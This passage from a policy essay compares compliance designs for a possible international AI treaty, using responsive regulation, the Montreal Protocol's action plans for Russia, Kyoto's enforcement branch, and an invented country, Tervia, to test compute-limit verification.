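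The leading powers may not accept terms like these. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. The paper also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Both countries also hope that very advanced AI would bring a strategic advantage no rival could match. Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding coordination to become possible only after a crisis, and want governments to draft treaties in advance.

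Their account supports the enforcement school's view that a compute limit would create a strong temptation to cheat. It also exposes a weakness in relying on strong penalties, because the governments that would have to agree to them are the ones most likely to face them. Downs and colleagues noticed a similar problem in trade, where leaders kept penalties low because they expected to want to break the rules occasionally. The same researchers suggest that a smaller group of committed states can sometimes agree on stricter rules and enforce them. For frontier AI, such a group would leave out many of the developers the limit is meant to restrain if it did not include the United States or China.

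## The case for a two-track design

The managerial and enforcement schools may each be right about different breaches. Some states break an obligation because they are unable to meet it and others because they are unwilling to, and a large treaty will probably have members of both kinds. A two-track design therefore includes both help and penalties, with rules for deciding which a state receives.

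The European Union offers evidence that the two causes coexist. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) examined why member states broke EU law. When the EU adopted air pollution rules based on Germany's, Germany had little to change, but Spain refused to carry them out because of the cost. Finland had a constitutional problem, because the semi-autonomous Åland Islands had their own law-making powers, which delayed EU legislation for the whole country. Infringement proceedings against Finland fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999, after it found a way round the problem.

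### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory of how to combine help and penalties comes from business regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors in industries such as nursing homes and coal mining. He found that managers cared about both money and behaving responsibly, in proportions that varied from day to day. Greedy managers will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but punishing every violation insults people who were trying to comply.

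Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until a firm cheats, then punishes it, and cooperates again once the firm complies. The political scientist John Scholz had already recommended this strategy, based on a model in which firms care only about costs. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the 5% faced a credible threat.

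A regulator's threats are more credible if it has several punishments to choose from. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange these in an "enforcement pyramid". One example starts with persuasion, then moves up to a warning letter, a fine, prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of a licence. Most cases stay at the bottom. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can almost never use that power, and the stations know this. An AI treaty whose only response was to bomb a data centre would have the same problem. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later online summary of the theory, adds a second pyramid of "supports", which builds on what firms already do well.

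Ayres and Braithwaite also claim that the heavier a regulator's maximum punishment, the more cases settle at the lowest level of enforcement. A survey of 96 Australian agencies did find a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, including a central bank that could take over other banks. But the survey could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, and an agency may also leave its powers unused because it is reluctant to confront an industry.

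### Combined systems between states

Tallberg found that the EU escalates in a similar way, starting with funding and advice and ending with fines. From 1978 to 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened 15,577 formal cases against twelve member states. Only 38% reached the next formal stage and 11% went to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the court has been able to fine a state that ignores its judgments. The Commission proposed such fines in 21 cases between 1997 and 2000, and the court had to impose only one, on Greece.

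Tallberg attributes states' compliance to the combination of help and pressure. Fines cannot explain all of it, because the EU could not impose them for most of those years and states still settled most cases early. The better evidence for penalties comes from states that had already lost in court. The backlog of ignored judgments grew until fines became available, and France then settled a case eleven years after losing it.

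Legal scholars have made the same argument about environmental treaties. Brunnée (2003), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, argues that persuasion and sanctions can strengthen each other, and that the enforcement school does not explain how states come to accept effective sanctions. Brunnée thinks states must first develop shared understandings and procedures they regard as legitimate. The UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC 2007) reports a related conclusion by Wettestad, who wanted Kyoto's committee to concentrate on assistance and keep enforcement as a "hidden" stick. If Brunnée is right, a new AI treaty might have to rely mostly on help in its early years, which is a problem if its hard limits matter from the first day.

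### Sorting by obligation or by behaviour

A treaty can sort cases by obligation or by behaviour. If it sorts by obligation, its text assigns each duty to a track in advance. A state that misses a report gets help, and a state that breaks a limit faces consequences, whatever the reason. The precedent is the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee, which has separate facilitative and enforcement branches. If the treaty sorts by behaviour, as responsive regulation does, every case starts with help, and the measures get tougher only if the state does not respond.

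Sorting by obligation is predictable and gives a committee less room to favour powerful members, but it largely ignores why a state failed. Sorting by behaviour can match the response to the cause, but somebody has to judge whether a government is acting in good faith, and its allies and rivals will probably disagree about that.

Reporting duties are also hard to separate from limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how inspectors could check a cap on the computing power that a state or company owns by collecting declarations of ownership and then searching for undeclared clusters. A missing declaration is therefore a reporting failure that also weakens the check on the limit. Kyoto's drafters faced a similar problem with emissions inventories and, as Brunnée describes, assigned them to the enforcement branch along with the targets.

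### A ladder for unclear evidence

Baker and colleagues also propose an escalation ladder for AI agreements. It applies when inspectors cannot tell whether a state has complied, not when a breach has been proven.

The inspectors begin by asking for clarification. If doubts remain, they can open a focused investigation, which applies their usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site or organisation, for example by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. They can then use more intrusive checks. Automated tests would normally show only whether a model or workload complied, to protect commercial and military secrets, but they could be set to reveal more, and eventually inspectors might read the code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. Finally, the other parties could impose a partial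 penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, so that a state could not commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones.

In responsive regulation, a firm moves up the pyramid by refusing to comply. On Baker and colleagues' ladder, a state that has answered every question can still move up because the evidence is unclear. A partial penalty could therefore fall on an innocent state, the kind of mistake Downs feared would start a cycle of retaliation. Baker and colleagues do give bad behaviour some weight, noting that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself and that nuclear inspectors may treat refusal as a sign of a violation. The ladder includes no assistance, so a two-track treaty would have to add it.

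### A site declared three months late

Suppose that Tervia, an invented country, belongs to an AI treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The treaty also requires governments to declare every large computing site before it opens. A site with 20,000 H100 chips opens in Tervia on 1 January. The government declares it on 1 April, explaining that a provincial authority licensed the site and never told the ministry.

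This may well be true. But if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could have passed the treaty's limit for one run in about 35 hours. In 90 days it could have performed about sixty times that many operations.

If the treaty sorts by obligation, an official in the secretariat only has to compare the date of the declaration with the deadline before sending the case to a facilitative committee. The committee asks Tervia what went wrong and pays for a register that links provincial licences to the ministry. Nothing is frozen, and the site keeps running. A separate enforcement panel will act only if somebody brings it evidence of an oversized training run, and nobody has the job of looking for one. The facilitative committee might come across such evidence while helping. Requiring the committee to pass it on would give Tervia less reason to be open, but forbidding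 this could let the offer of help shield a serious breach.

The drafters could avoid this by sending every late declaration of a large site to the enforcement panel and attaching a mild consequence. For example, Tervia might have to stop large training runs at the site until it had accounted for the missing three months.

If the treaty sorts by behaviour, a single committee keeps the case and its inspectors try to establish what the site was doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several sources of evidence, including chip tracking, physical inspections and staff interviews. Another is "compute accounting", in which a site logs the work its chips have done and inspectors check the log, partly by rerunning some of the work. The site passes if too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have taken place.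 This would be a demanding test for Tervia. Because 35 hours is 1.6% of 90 days, the inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the site's capacity to rule out a forbidden run.

The steps in the following table come from Baker and colleagues. The events, the voting rules and the freezes are invented.

| Step | What prompts it in Tervia's case | Who authorises it | What is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
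| Clarification | The late declaration | The inspectors | Only the evidence: Tervia must keep all logs and leave the chips where they are |
| Focused investigation | Two weeks of logs are missing | The inspectors | The evidence, and any expansion of the site |
| More intrusive checks | Repeated workloads do not match the logs | The committee, with Tervia's consent | Large training runs at the site |
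| Pause | Tervia refuses consent | The committee, by a two-thirds vote that it must renew every fortnight | The whole site |
| Partial penalty | A third unexplained gap in two years | The meeting of the parties | Part of Tervia's allowance of computing power |

If the logs are complete and Tervia accepts help with its register, the case ends at the first step without a penalty. If the inspectors find an oversized run, the evidence is no longer ambiguous and the parties can consider the full penalty. The votes follow a suggestion by Baker and colleagues that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. The early freeze on evidence places little burden on an honest government and stops a dishonest one from destroying records in the meantime. Even a full pause stops work only at sites that inspectors know about, and it does nothing about a model that Tervia has already trained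 and copied elsewhere.

### Cheats who plead incapacity

Tervia's story about the provincial authority would be easy to invent. A government that wanted to cheat could plead incapacity, accept advice and keep its forbidden project going. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research by Langbein and Kerwin showing that firms can gain by negotiating instead of complying. A firm at least postpones its costs, and it may also win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the regulator should make delay expensive, with more inspections and heavier penalties the longer a firm holds out.

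Offering help can also test a government's claim that it lacks the capacity to comply. A government that really lacks a register should welcome experts who can build one, while one that is hiding something has reason to keep them away from the logs. The test is imperfect because honest governments also guard secrets, and a careful cheat could let the experts into the ministry but keep them out of the relevant site.

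Ayres and Braithwaite concede a more serious weakness, which is that tit-for-tat depends on repeated encounters. A firm that cares only about profit and meets the regulator once will cheat. If one forbidden training run could give a state a lasting advantage, penalties might come too late to matter. Ayres and Braithwaite reject automatic punishment in every one-off encounter because of the cost, but they accept that a state can afford it for the most serious offences. This favours sorting by obligation for hard limits, so that a plea of incapacity would not change the track. Sorting by behaviour suits reporting and conduct duties better, because they recur every year.

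### Honest reports under threat

The threat of penalties could also discourage honest reporting, even if the committee rarely imposes them. A government that admits it filed a declaration late cannot be sure that its case will not escalate to penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite found that inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones received tips. In American and Australian nursing homes, nearly every inspection team got a useful tip from staff. But they also argue that people inform partly because they fear punishment themselves, and an agency that never punishes removes that motive. The evidence applies only partly to treaties, because these informants were employees reporting on their employers. The closest equivalent is an engineer at Tervia's site who talks to an inspector, not the Tervian government reporting itself.

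A treaty could encourage governments to confess by punishing concealment much more heavily than the original failure. In the earlier example of the stolen AI model, silence carried an expected penalty of 20, so a state would still do better to confess if the penalty for confessing were 10. A state that confessed to breaking a compute limit would also have to give up the forbidden model. Otherwise it could cheat, accept the small penalty and keep what it had gained.

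### The top of the ladder

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote about regulators who can take away a firm's licence, but no authority has comparable power over states. Tallberg considers the EU's system more effective than most partly because an independent Commission and court run it, whereas in most treaties the members have to police one another. Tervia might believe that a committee would pause its site, but a country with many allies, or a veto, might not.

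Powerful states could still threaten one another directly, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows military strikes as a last resort. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) warns against relying on such threats. He accepts that violence at the peak of an enforcement pyramid can be counterproductive, which limits responsive regulatory theory's claim that tough sanctions at the peak lead more cases to be resolved by persuasion. An AI treaty would therefore need penalties short of force that even a leading power would want to avoid, such as losing access to advanced chips or to other members' markets.

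## The Montreal Protocol: action plans and the return to compliance

The Montreal Protocol's handling of Russia in the 1990s is the closest an environmental treaty has come to dealing with a powerful state in breach. Russia had a veto in the UN Security Council and had recently made about a tenth of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals. It warned that it might miss the protocol's deadline for giving them up, and it closed the factories that made them five years late, under an action plan. Supporters of cooperative handling can count this as a success, but Russia also received foreign money, accepted limits on its trade and went through an economic collapse, and each of these could explain part of the result.

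### The rules of the procedure

When governments signed the protocol in 1987, they left its non-compliance procedure for later. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure near the end of the negotiations, and that some European delegates suspected this was a tactic to clutter the agenda. In 1990 the parties adopted an interim procedure with a committee of five states. Norway and others wanted a tougher procedure, and the final version, adopted in 1992, doubled the committee's size and added a list of possible measures. The parties revised the procedure in 1998.

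The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the current rules. The meeting of the parties elects ten states to the protocol's compliance committee, called the Implementation Committee, for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions. A state can serve two terms in a row and must then stay off for a year. Because governments hold the seats, elections can become political. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, a dispute over the Eastern European seat held up the parties' meeting in November 2025. The parties scheduled an extraordinary meeting for July 2026 to fill the seat. The Ozone Secretariat noted that a vote would be the first failure to reach consensus in the protocol's 40-year history.

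A party can open a case about another party or about itself, and the secretariat can also open one. When one party complains about another, the secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the accused party. It sends a reminder if it receives no reply within three months, and it must pass the file to the committee within six months. A party that reports itself must have concluded that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". Victor found that up to the end of 1995, parties had reported themselves in every case about a limit on chemicals.

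The committee looks for an "amicable solution" that respects the protocol. Since the 1998 revision, it has also had to identify the facts and possible causes of each case as best it can. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It must send its report to the parties at least six weeks before their meeting. In the period Victor studied, the parties never departed substantially from the committee's recommendations.

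The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three classes of measure that the meeting might take:

- **A:** assistance, such as help with collecting data, technical advice, technology, money and training.
- **B:** cautions.
- **C:** suspension of specific rights and privileges under the protocol, with or without a time limit. These include rights concerning production, consumption, trade, technology and funding.

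The list does not require the parties to begin with assistance, and it contains no fines. In 1996, Victor thought the list had not affected any party's behaviour and never would. Two years later, the parties cited all three classes in a single decision about Russia.

### Inside an action plan

The party in breach drafts its own plan, often with outside help. Denmark, for example, helped Russia prepare its programme. The committee reviews the draft with technical experts and can send it back. It judged the first plans from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine inadequate and asked each government for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. Once the committee is satisfied, the meeting of the parties writes the main commitments into a decision.

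The central commitment in an action plan is a series of yearly maximums that fall until they reach the treaty's limit. They usually apply to consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes none of a chemical can therefore meet its maximum by limiting imports, so plans rely heavily on import licences. Importers need a licence for each shipment, and the government can stop issuing them once the year's maximum is reached.

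Uzbekistan, for example, promised in 1998 to end its imports by 2002. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010) describes how the government licensed and taxed imports, banned most CFCs, and made businesses report what they bought, used and stored. An international project trained more than 320 customs officers and inspectors and supplied 19 machines for identifying refrigerants. Fines for smuggling were small, but drivers who were caught faced extremely long delays on later trips, which proved a significant deterrent.

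The party then reports its figures each year, and the committee compares them with the plan. The excess is still unlawful under the plan, but the other parties treat the country differently. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, adopted in 1998, Russia would be treated "in the same manner as a Party in good standing" and keep receiving assistance while it met its commitments. If it missed its dates, the parties would consider suspending its rights and might stop other countries from supplying it with the chemicals. Later plans include much the same warning.

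### Russia's five years

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they might be unable to give up CFCs and several other chemicals by 1 January 1996, as the protocol required. They asked the meeting of the parties for five more years. The committee took up the request instead, treated it as a set of self-reports and considered each country separately.

These countries were admitting that they would probably breach the protocol in the future. Russia was still within its limits in 1995 by its own figures, although Victor notes that many observers privately doubted those figures and could not check them independently. The admission was not entirely voluntary. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, had set money aside for these countries, but it wanted the committee and the parties to approve their plans before it paid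 for more projects.

The committee also proposed stopping some exports. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, agreed. Russia objected because it planned to sell recycled chemicals abroad for hard currency. The compromise, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, allowed Russia to sell to other former Soviet states if it ensured they did not resell the chemicals elsewhere. The wording did not clearly forbid direct sales to developing countries. The parties adopted the decision "by consensus" with Russia dissenting. Victor suggests that, on one reading of the text, the export restrictions were the first substantial trade sanctions applied under the protocol.

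The decision also made aid to Russia conditional on its settling any questions about its reports or actions with the committee. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions to the protocol's own fund, but the parties informally set this debt aside. Victor thinks that pressing for it might have deterred the three from coming forward.

In 1996 Russia consumed 13,955 tonnes of the chemicals, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, when it should have consumed almost none. The following table compares its main commitments with the results.

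| Commitment | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFC production in 1996 | 28,000 tonnes | 16,770 tonnes |
| Consumption in 1999 | At most 6,280 tonnes of the main CFCs and 960 of halons (fire-fighting chemicals) | Missed |
| End of CFC and halon production | 1 June 2000 | CFC production closed on 20 December 2000 |
| End of consumption | 1 June 2000 | Missed, but data for 2001 showed a complete phase-out |

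The 1996 benchmark was shallow, in the terms used by Downs and colleagues. Russia's production was already 40% below it, so meeting it proved little. Russia missed the later benchmarks, which were demanding. It was denied a five-year extension, yet it ended CFC production less than two weeks before that extension would have expired.

The parties did not act on their warning either, and adopted no decision on Russia in 1999 or 2000. In 2001 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* recorded the missed benchmarks, welcomed the closure of Russia's CFC factories and recommended further help. With the factories already shut, a penalty would have served little purpose. The threat to cut off supplies had been weak anyway, because Russia made more CFCs than it used. It would have mattered more to a country that depended on imports.

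### What closed the factories

Much of the fall in Russian consumption happened before the plan could have had any effect. Russia consumed about 49,000 tonnes in 1992, and by 1996 consumption had dropped by more than 70%. The first large GEF grant took effect only at the end of September 1996. The pattern was similar in all 18 former communist countries that the GEF supported. Their consumption fell from about 304,000 tonnes in 1986 to 21,000 in 1996, and the GEF Evaluation Office attributes much of this fall to the poor economic conditions that followed the collapse of communism.

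Russian production of the chemicals, however, doubled in the two years before the factories closed, while the plan was in force. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) gives output as 14,196 tonnes in 1998, 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000. Customers may have been building up stocks before supplies ended, but neither the plan nor the recession was about to end production by itself. The World Bank had concluded that factories would go on meeting demand unless somebody paid them to stop, and that users would be slow to switch while cheap Russian chemicals were available.

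The World Bank therefore set up a separate programme to buy out the producers. Ten governments committed $19 million at a meeting in Moscow in October 1998, according to *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, an article on the environmental news site edie. The GEF supplied most of the rest. Seven companies received the money, but only after the closures had been confirmed, as edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* explains. The World Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years.

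The programme cost about $26 million and permanently closed 140,000 tonnes of annual production capacity. The World Bank put the cost at 90 cents per kilogram of annual production eliminated, based on output in 2000, the highest of the three years. Using 1998 output would roughly double the figure to $1.85, which still seems cheap.

The GEF also spent about $39 million to help companies replace the chemicals they used, and the companies added about $24 million. The Russian government provided no direct funding. Some of the spending had little effect. One maker of medical sprays installed new equipment but kept using ozone-depleting propellant, and the World Bank considered at least part of the company's grant recoverable.

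The buyout probably best explains why production ended, but the plan and the money were closely linked. The GEF could use the committee's approval to decide whether a country's programme deserved support, and Russia supplied its full baseline data only when the committee would not approve a plan without it. The plan also gave donors a closing date to aim for. Without it, the money might have come later or paid for less. The plan's yearly limits, however, seem to have done little to restrain Russian output.

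### Money and deadlines elsewhere

Developing countries draw on the Multilateral Fund, which the protocol's parties set up in the early 1990s to pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. By November 2023 it had received $5 billion in contributions, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. Decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the fund alone.

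The GEF Evaluation Office compared the two funds, and its findings suggest that funding works best when combined with a deadline. In Brazil, the Multilateral Fund began paying in 1991, but consumption stopped rising with economic growth only in 2000, when a freeze on consumption took effect. For years after its funding began, Cameroon imported two to three times as much as it had consumed in 1991, perhaps to build stocks before the limits took effect. The evaluators thought the limits were probably the main cause of the eventual falls in consumption in both countries. In Egypt, however, consumption began to fall two years after the funding arrived, long before the country's first large cut was due.

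In a small sample, the countries funded by the GEF also phased out the chemicals about four times as fast as those funded by the Multilateral Fund. The evaluators attribute this to the tighter time limits the parties had set for the GEF-funded countries.

Of the 18 former communist countries, 15 broke the protocol's requirements in at least one year between 1995 and 2006. From 2007 until the evaluation ended, the parties had no cause to adopt a decision against any of them. The GEF Evaluation Office sees this as a sign that GEF funding worked. However, its evaluation had no control group, and it credits the funding with breaking the link between economic growth and consumption of ozone-depleting substances mainly because the break came soon after the funding. The deadlines, action plans and funding also came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

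A return to compliance did not always last. Kazakhstan phased out CFCs one year late, with GEF support, and then exceeded its limit for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a later group of refrigerants, every year from 2004 to 2007. It has had a further action plan since 2017, which was still on the committee's agenda in 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. North Korea and Libya also had plans in 2025. That November the parties adopted a decision on Libya's adherence to its commitments and, although North Korea had a plan, a new decision on its non-compliance.

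### Pressure behind the help

The Montreal procedure is often described as facilitative, and its tone generally was, but it also used pressure, even in its first major cases. The committee worked on solutions, was patient with Russia for years and overlooked an unpaid debt. Yet Russia accepted trade conditions it had objected to, could lose its funding if it stopped cooperating, and received an explicit warning about its treaty rights. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which discouraged members from leaving.

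The parties threatened Russia with suspension but imposed no formal penalty. The conditions on aid would probably count as enforcement under Downs's broader definition. Victor found that the committee's "soft" methods worked better because they had a "hard" edge. He cites Mauritania, which responded almost at once when the parties threatened to cut off its funding over missing data.

Withholding aid has no effect on a country that receives none, and Victor warns that using it often could drive poorer countries to produce the chemicals outside the treaty. Developing countries resisted a stronger procedure because many had joined to avoid trade restrictions and were unsure they could meet the protocol's strict limits. Patrick Széll, who chaired the group that designed the procedure, thought that stricter obligations generally come with weaker supervision. Victor agrees that this happened at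 Montreal but thinks negotiators could avoid it by settling the obligations and the procedure together. Drafters of an AI treaty would have reason to do the same, because a government asked to accept a strict compute limit will want to know what happens if it exceeds that limit.

### An action plan for AI chips

Suppose an AI treaty requires large clusters of AI chips to be kept in monitored sites, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Tervia, the invented country from earlier sections, admits that it has missed the deadline and that about 40,000 chips are still in ordinary data centres. A plan modelled on Montreal's might look like this.

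| Deadline | Benchmark | What inspectors could measure |
|---|---|---|
| At once | No training run above the treaty's limit | Logged work at known sites |
| Month 3 | An inventory of all covered chips, with serial numbers and locations | Agreement with sales and customs records, and with a random sample of sites |
| Month 6 | Licences for importing, selling and moving chips | Whether the system operates, and how many shipments lack a licence |
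| Month 12 | At most 20,000 chips outside monitored sites | The number of declared chips |
| Month 18 | A security audit of every large site | Whether the audit took place and the operator fixed the faults |
| Month 24 | No covered chips outside monitored sites, and safety tests on the most capable models | The number of declared chips, and whether developers ran the agreed tests |

The chip benchmarks are the easiest to measure, because chips are physical objects made by a limited number of companies. If one in twenty sites on a long inventory had a false entry, inspectors who visited 59 sites at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The sample would not include a cluster that Tervia never declared, so inspectors would also need records from the companies that sold the chips.

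Audits and tests are harder to turn into benchmarks. An inspector can confirm that an audit took place, but not that the site would stop a skilled thief. A developer can run every agreed test and still miss something its model can do. The plan could set dates for completing work and correcting faults, but meeting them would be weaker evidence of safety than a falling chip count is of progress towards monitoring.

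Yearly limits also work poorly for some AI obligations. They worked for refrigerants because 5,000 tonnes above the limit does roughly half as much damage as 10,000. A plan that allowed Tervia two forbidden training runs this year and one the next would make little sense, since a single run might produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Tervia can reasonably have two years to move its chips, but the ban on large runs has to apply from the first day. Russia's output rose before the closures, and AI companies might likewise hurry to finish valuable training runs before inspectors arrive.

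Donors could help Tervia pay for the move and, as in the Russian buyout, release the money only after inspectors had confirmed each step. Such payments would be less useful with the countries that lead in AI. A government that expects large military or commercial gains from a forbidden model is unlikely to give it up for a grant, and the $26 million that ended production of these chemicals at seven Russian companies would be a trivial sum to a leading AI developer. The Russian companies could also use their payments to develop new products, while a developer that gave up its most capable models might have nothing as valuable to replace them.

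### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of every Montreal action plan, listing each yearly benchmark, the country's result, and the dates when money arrived and when the parties issued warnings. If consumption usually fell after a plan was adopted but before any money was paid, the plan would deserve much of the credit. If countries kept missing their benchmarks until the money arrived, the managerial school could still claim that assistance worked, but not that planning and dialogue worked alone. Comparing these cases with similar breaches that the parties handled without a plan would help show how many countries would have returned to compliance anyway.

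Parties that receive no aid would provide a cleaner test of whether the procedure itself restores compliance. Israel, which reported its own excess consumption of refrigerants in 2025, cannot draw on the Multilateral Fund because it is classed as a developed country. If it returns to its limit on schedule, money from the fund cannot be the reason. The results would also need independent confirmation, because the committee relies mainly on figures from governments, and the discovery of secret CFC-11 production showed that a large breach can go unreported.

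Even a good record in these cases would leave some doubt about whether action plans would work for AI. The closest test would be a prosperous country that gave up a growing and profitable activity under an action plan without being paid to do so. Russia does not meet that test, because its chemical industry was not prosperous and was paid to comply.

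## The Kyoto Protocol: what an enforcement branch added

Montreal's committee mixed help with pressure, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The Kyoto Protocol divided them between two branches of one committee, so its record is better evidence of what penalties add. Several governments that lost the right to trade emission permits fixed the problem and regained the right within a year. But Canada, which was far above its emissions limit, left the treaty before anyone could penalise it.

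The protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for a first "commitment period", from 2008 to 2012. Each country had an allowance, in tonnes, for the whole five years. It could buy permits from other countries if it needed more, or sell any it could spare.

### The two branches

The facilitative and enforcement branches each have ten members: one from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states, two from industrialised countries and two from developing countries. Members of the enforcement branch must have legal experience.

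Both branches try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a three-quarters majority. The enforcement branch also needs majorities among both its members from industrialised countries and its members from developing countries. If four of its ten members come from industrialised countries, two of them can block a decision that the other eight support. This protects the industrialised countries, which are the only ones the branch can penalise.

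The Kyoto Protocol divides cases between its two branches by the type of obligation. Under the United Nations rules, the enforcement branch deals with emissions limits, the measurement and reporting of emissions, and the conditions for trading. The facilitative branch advises on everything else and warns countries that may be about to miss their limits. Reporting belongs to the enforcement branch because the value of a permit depends on accurate emissions figures. A country that undercounted its emissions could sell permits it needed itself. The parties therefore made the right to trade depend on sound reporting, in a decision that appears in draft form in UNFCCC (2005).

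Most cases begin with the expert review teams that check each industrialised country's reports. If a team finds a problem that the country has not fixed, it raises a "question of implementation", and the committee's four officers send the question to a branch. A country can also report itself or another country, but the system does not depend on governments being willing to accuse each other.

The enforcement branch first checks that the question is well supported and not trivial. The country can then make a written submission, ask for a hearing and reply to a preliminary finding before the branch makes its final decision. The process takes about 35 weeks if everyone uses the full time allowed, or about 14 weeks if the right to trade is at stake. A country can appeal only a decision about its emissions limit, and only on the ground that the procedure was unfair. The decision stands unless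 three-quarters of the parties vote to override it.

### What the branch can impose

The enforcement branch declares a country non-compliant if it fails to measure or report its emissions properly. The country must then submit a plan within three months that analyses the causes and sets out measures to fix the problem within a year. If the failure means the country no longer meets the conditions for emissions trading, the branch also suspends its right to trade.

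A country that exceeds its emissions limit can still comply by buying permits until 100 days after the deadline for expert review of the final year. If it is still over the limit then, the enforcement branch declares it non-compliant, requires a compliance plan of up to three years, bans it from selling permits, and deducts 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

A country that was 10 million tonnes over its limit would therefore lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance for the second period. The extra 3 million works like interest on a loan, at about 5.4% a year over five years, which is not a very high rate for a government in difficulty.

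The ban on selling is weaker than it looks because a country that has exceeded its limit usually has no permits to spare. The deduction has a more serious flaw because it works only if the country accepts a limit for the next period. Governments negotiate those limits, so a country expecting to lose 13 million tonnes could ask for an allowance 13 million tonnes larger. It could also refuse a new limit, leaving nothing to deduct from. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but took no limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment containing the second-period limits entered into force only on the last day of 2020.

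### Why the consequences were never made binding

Article 18 of the protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Negotiators had seen this difficulty by 2000, when a draft published by the UNFCCC included an option to bar a state from joining the second commitment period unless it had also accepted an agreement on compliance. That would have prevented states from accepting new emission limits without the penalties, but a state could still have refused both.

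Governments dropped the option in the text they settled on in 2001 (UNFCCC 2001), which left the legal form of the procedure to the first meeting of the parties. At that meeting, in 2005, Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment, but the parties instead adopted the procedure by an ordinary decision. They agreed to consider an amendment by 2007 but never adopted one.

An ordinary decision let the committee start work in 2006 and applied the same rules to every party. An amendment would have taken years to ratify, and the governments most likely to face penalties would have had the least reason to ratify it.

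The lack of an amendment made little difference to trading. Other countries had agreed to trade only with those that met the conditions, so the branch could suspend a country's right to trade without that country's cooperation. It mattered more for the deduction, because a country could argue that it had no legal duty to accept a smaller allowance. Even a binding deduction would not have applied to a country that had left the Protocol.

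### The enforcement cases

The UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven countries. Most concerned the systems countries use to estimate their emissions or track their permits. The following table shows eight of the cases.

| Country | Problem | Final finding of non-compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Staffing and organisation of its emissions inventory | 17 April 2008 | Trading rights restored 13 November 2008 |
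| Canada | No registry, the electronic record of a country's permits | None | Case dropped 15 June 2008 |
| Croatia | Calculation of its allowance | 26 November 2009 | Trading rights restored 8 February 2012 |
| Romania | Inventory system | 27 August 2011 | Trading rights restored 13 July 2012 |
| Ukraine | Inventory system | 12 October 2011 | Trading rights restored 9 March 2012 |
| Lithuania | Inventory system | 21 December 2011 | Trading rights restored 24 October 2012 |
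| Slovakia | Inventory system and some emissions estimates | 17 August 2012 | Kept its trading rights |
| Liechtenstein | Emissions in the second period | 4 February 2025 | Decision on resolution 23 September 2025 |

The other four involved Bulgaria, Monaco, Kazakhstan and, for a second time, Ukraine. Kazakhstan's case concerned its inventory system and reporting, according to the Climate Litigation Database, and the branch also found that the country did not yet qualify to trade.

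Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights, and its problem resembled that of Tervia, the invented country whose only data official had left. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) describes how the Greek environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from a contractor in early 2007, then passed part of it to another contractor by the start of 2008. The reviewers could not meet the new staff or establish how the old team had handed over its knowledge. Greece also submitted an inventory in November 2007 that had been due in April.

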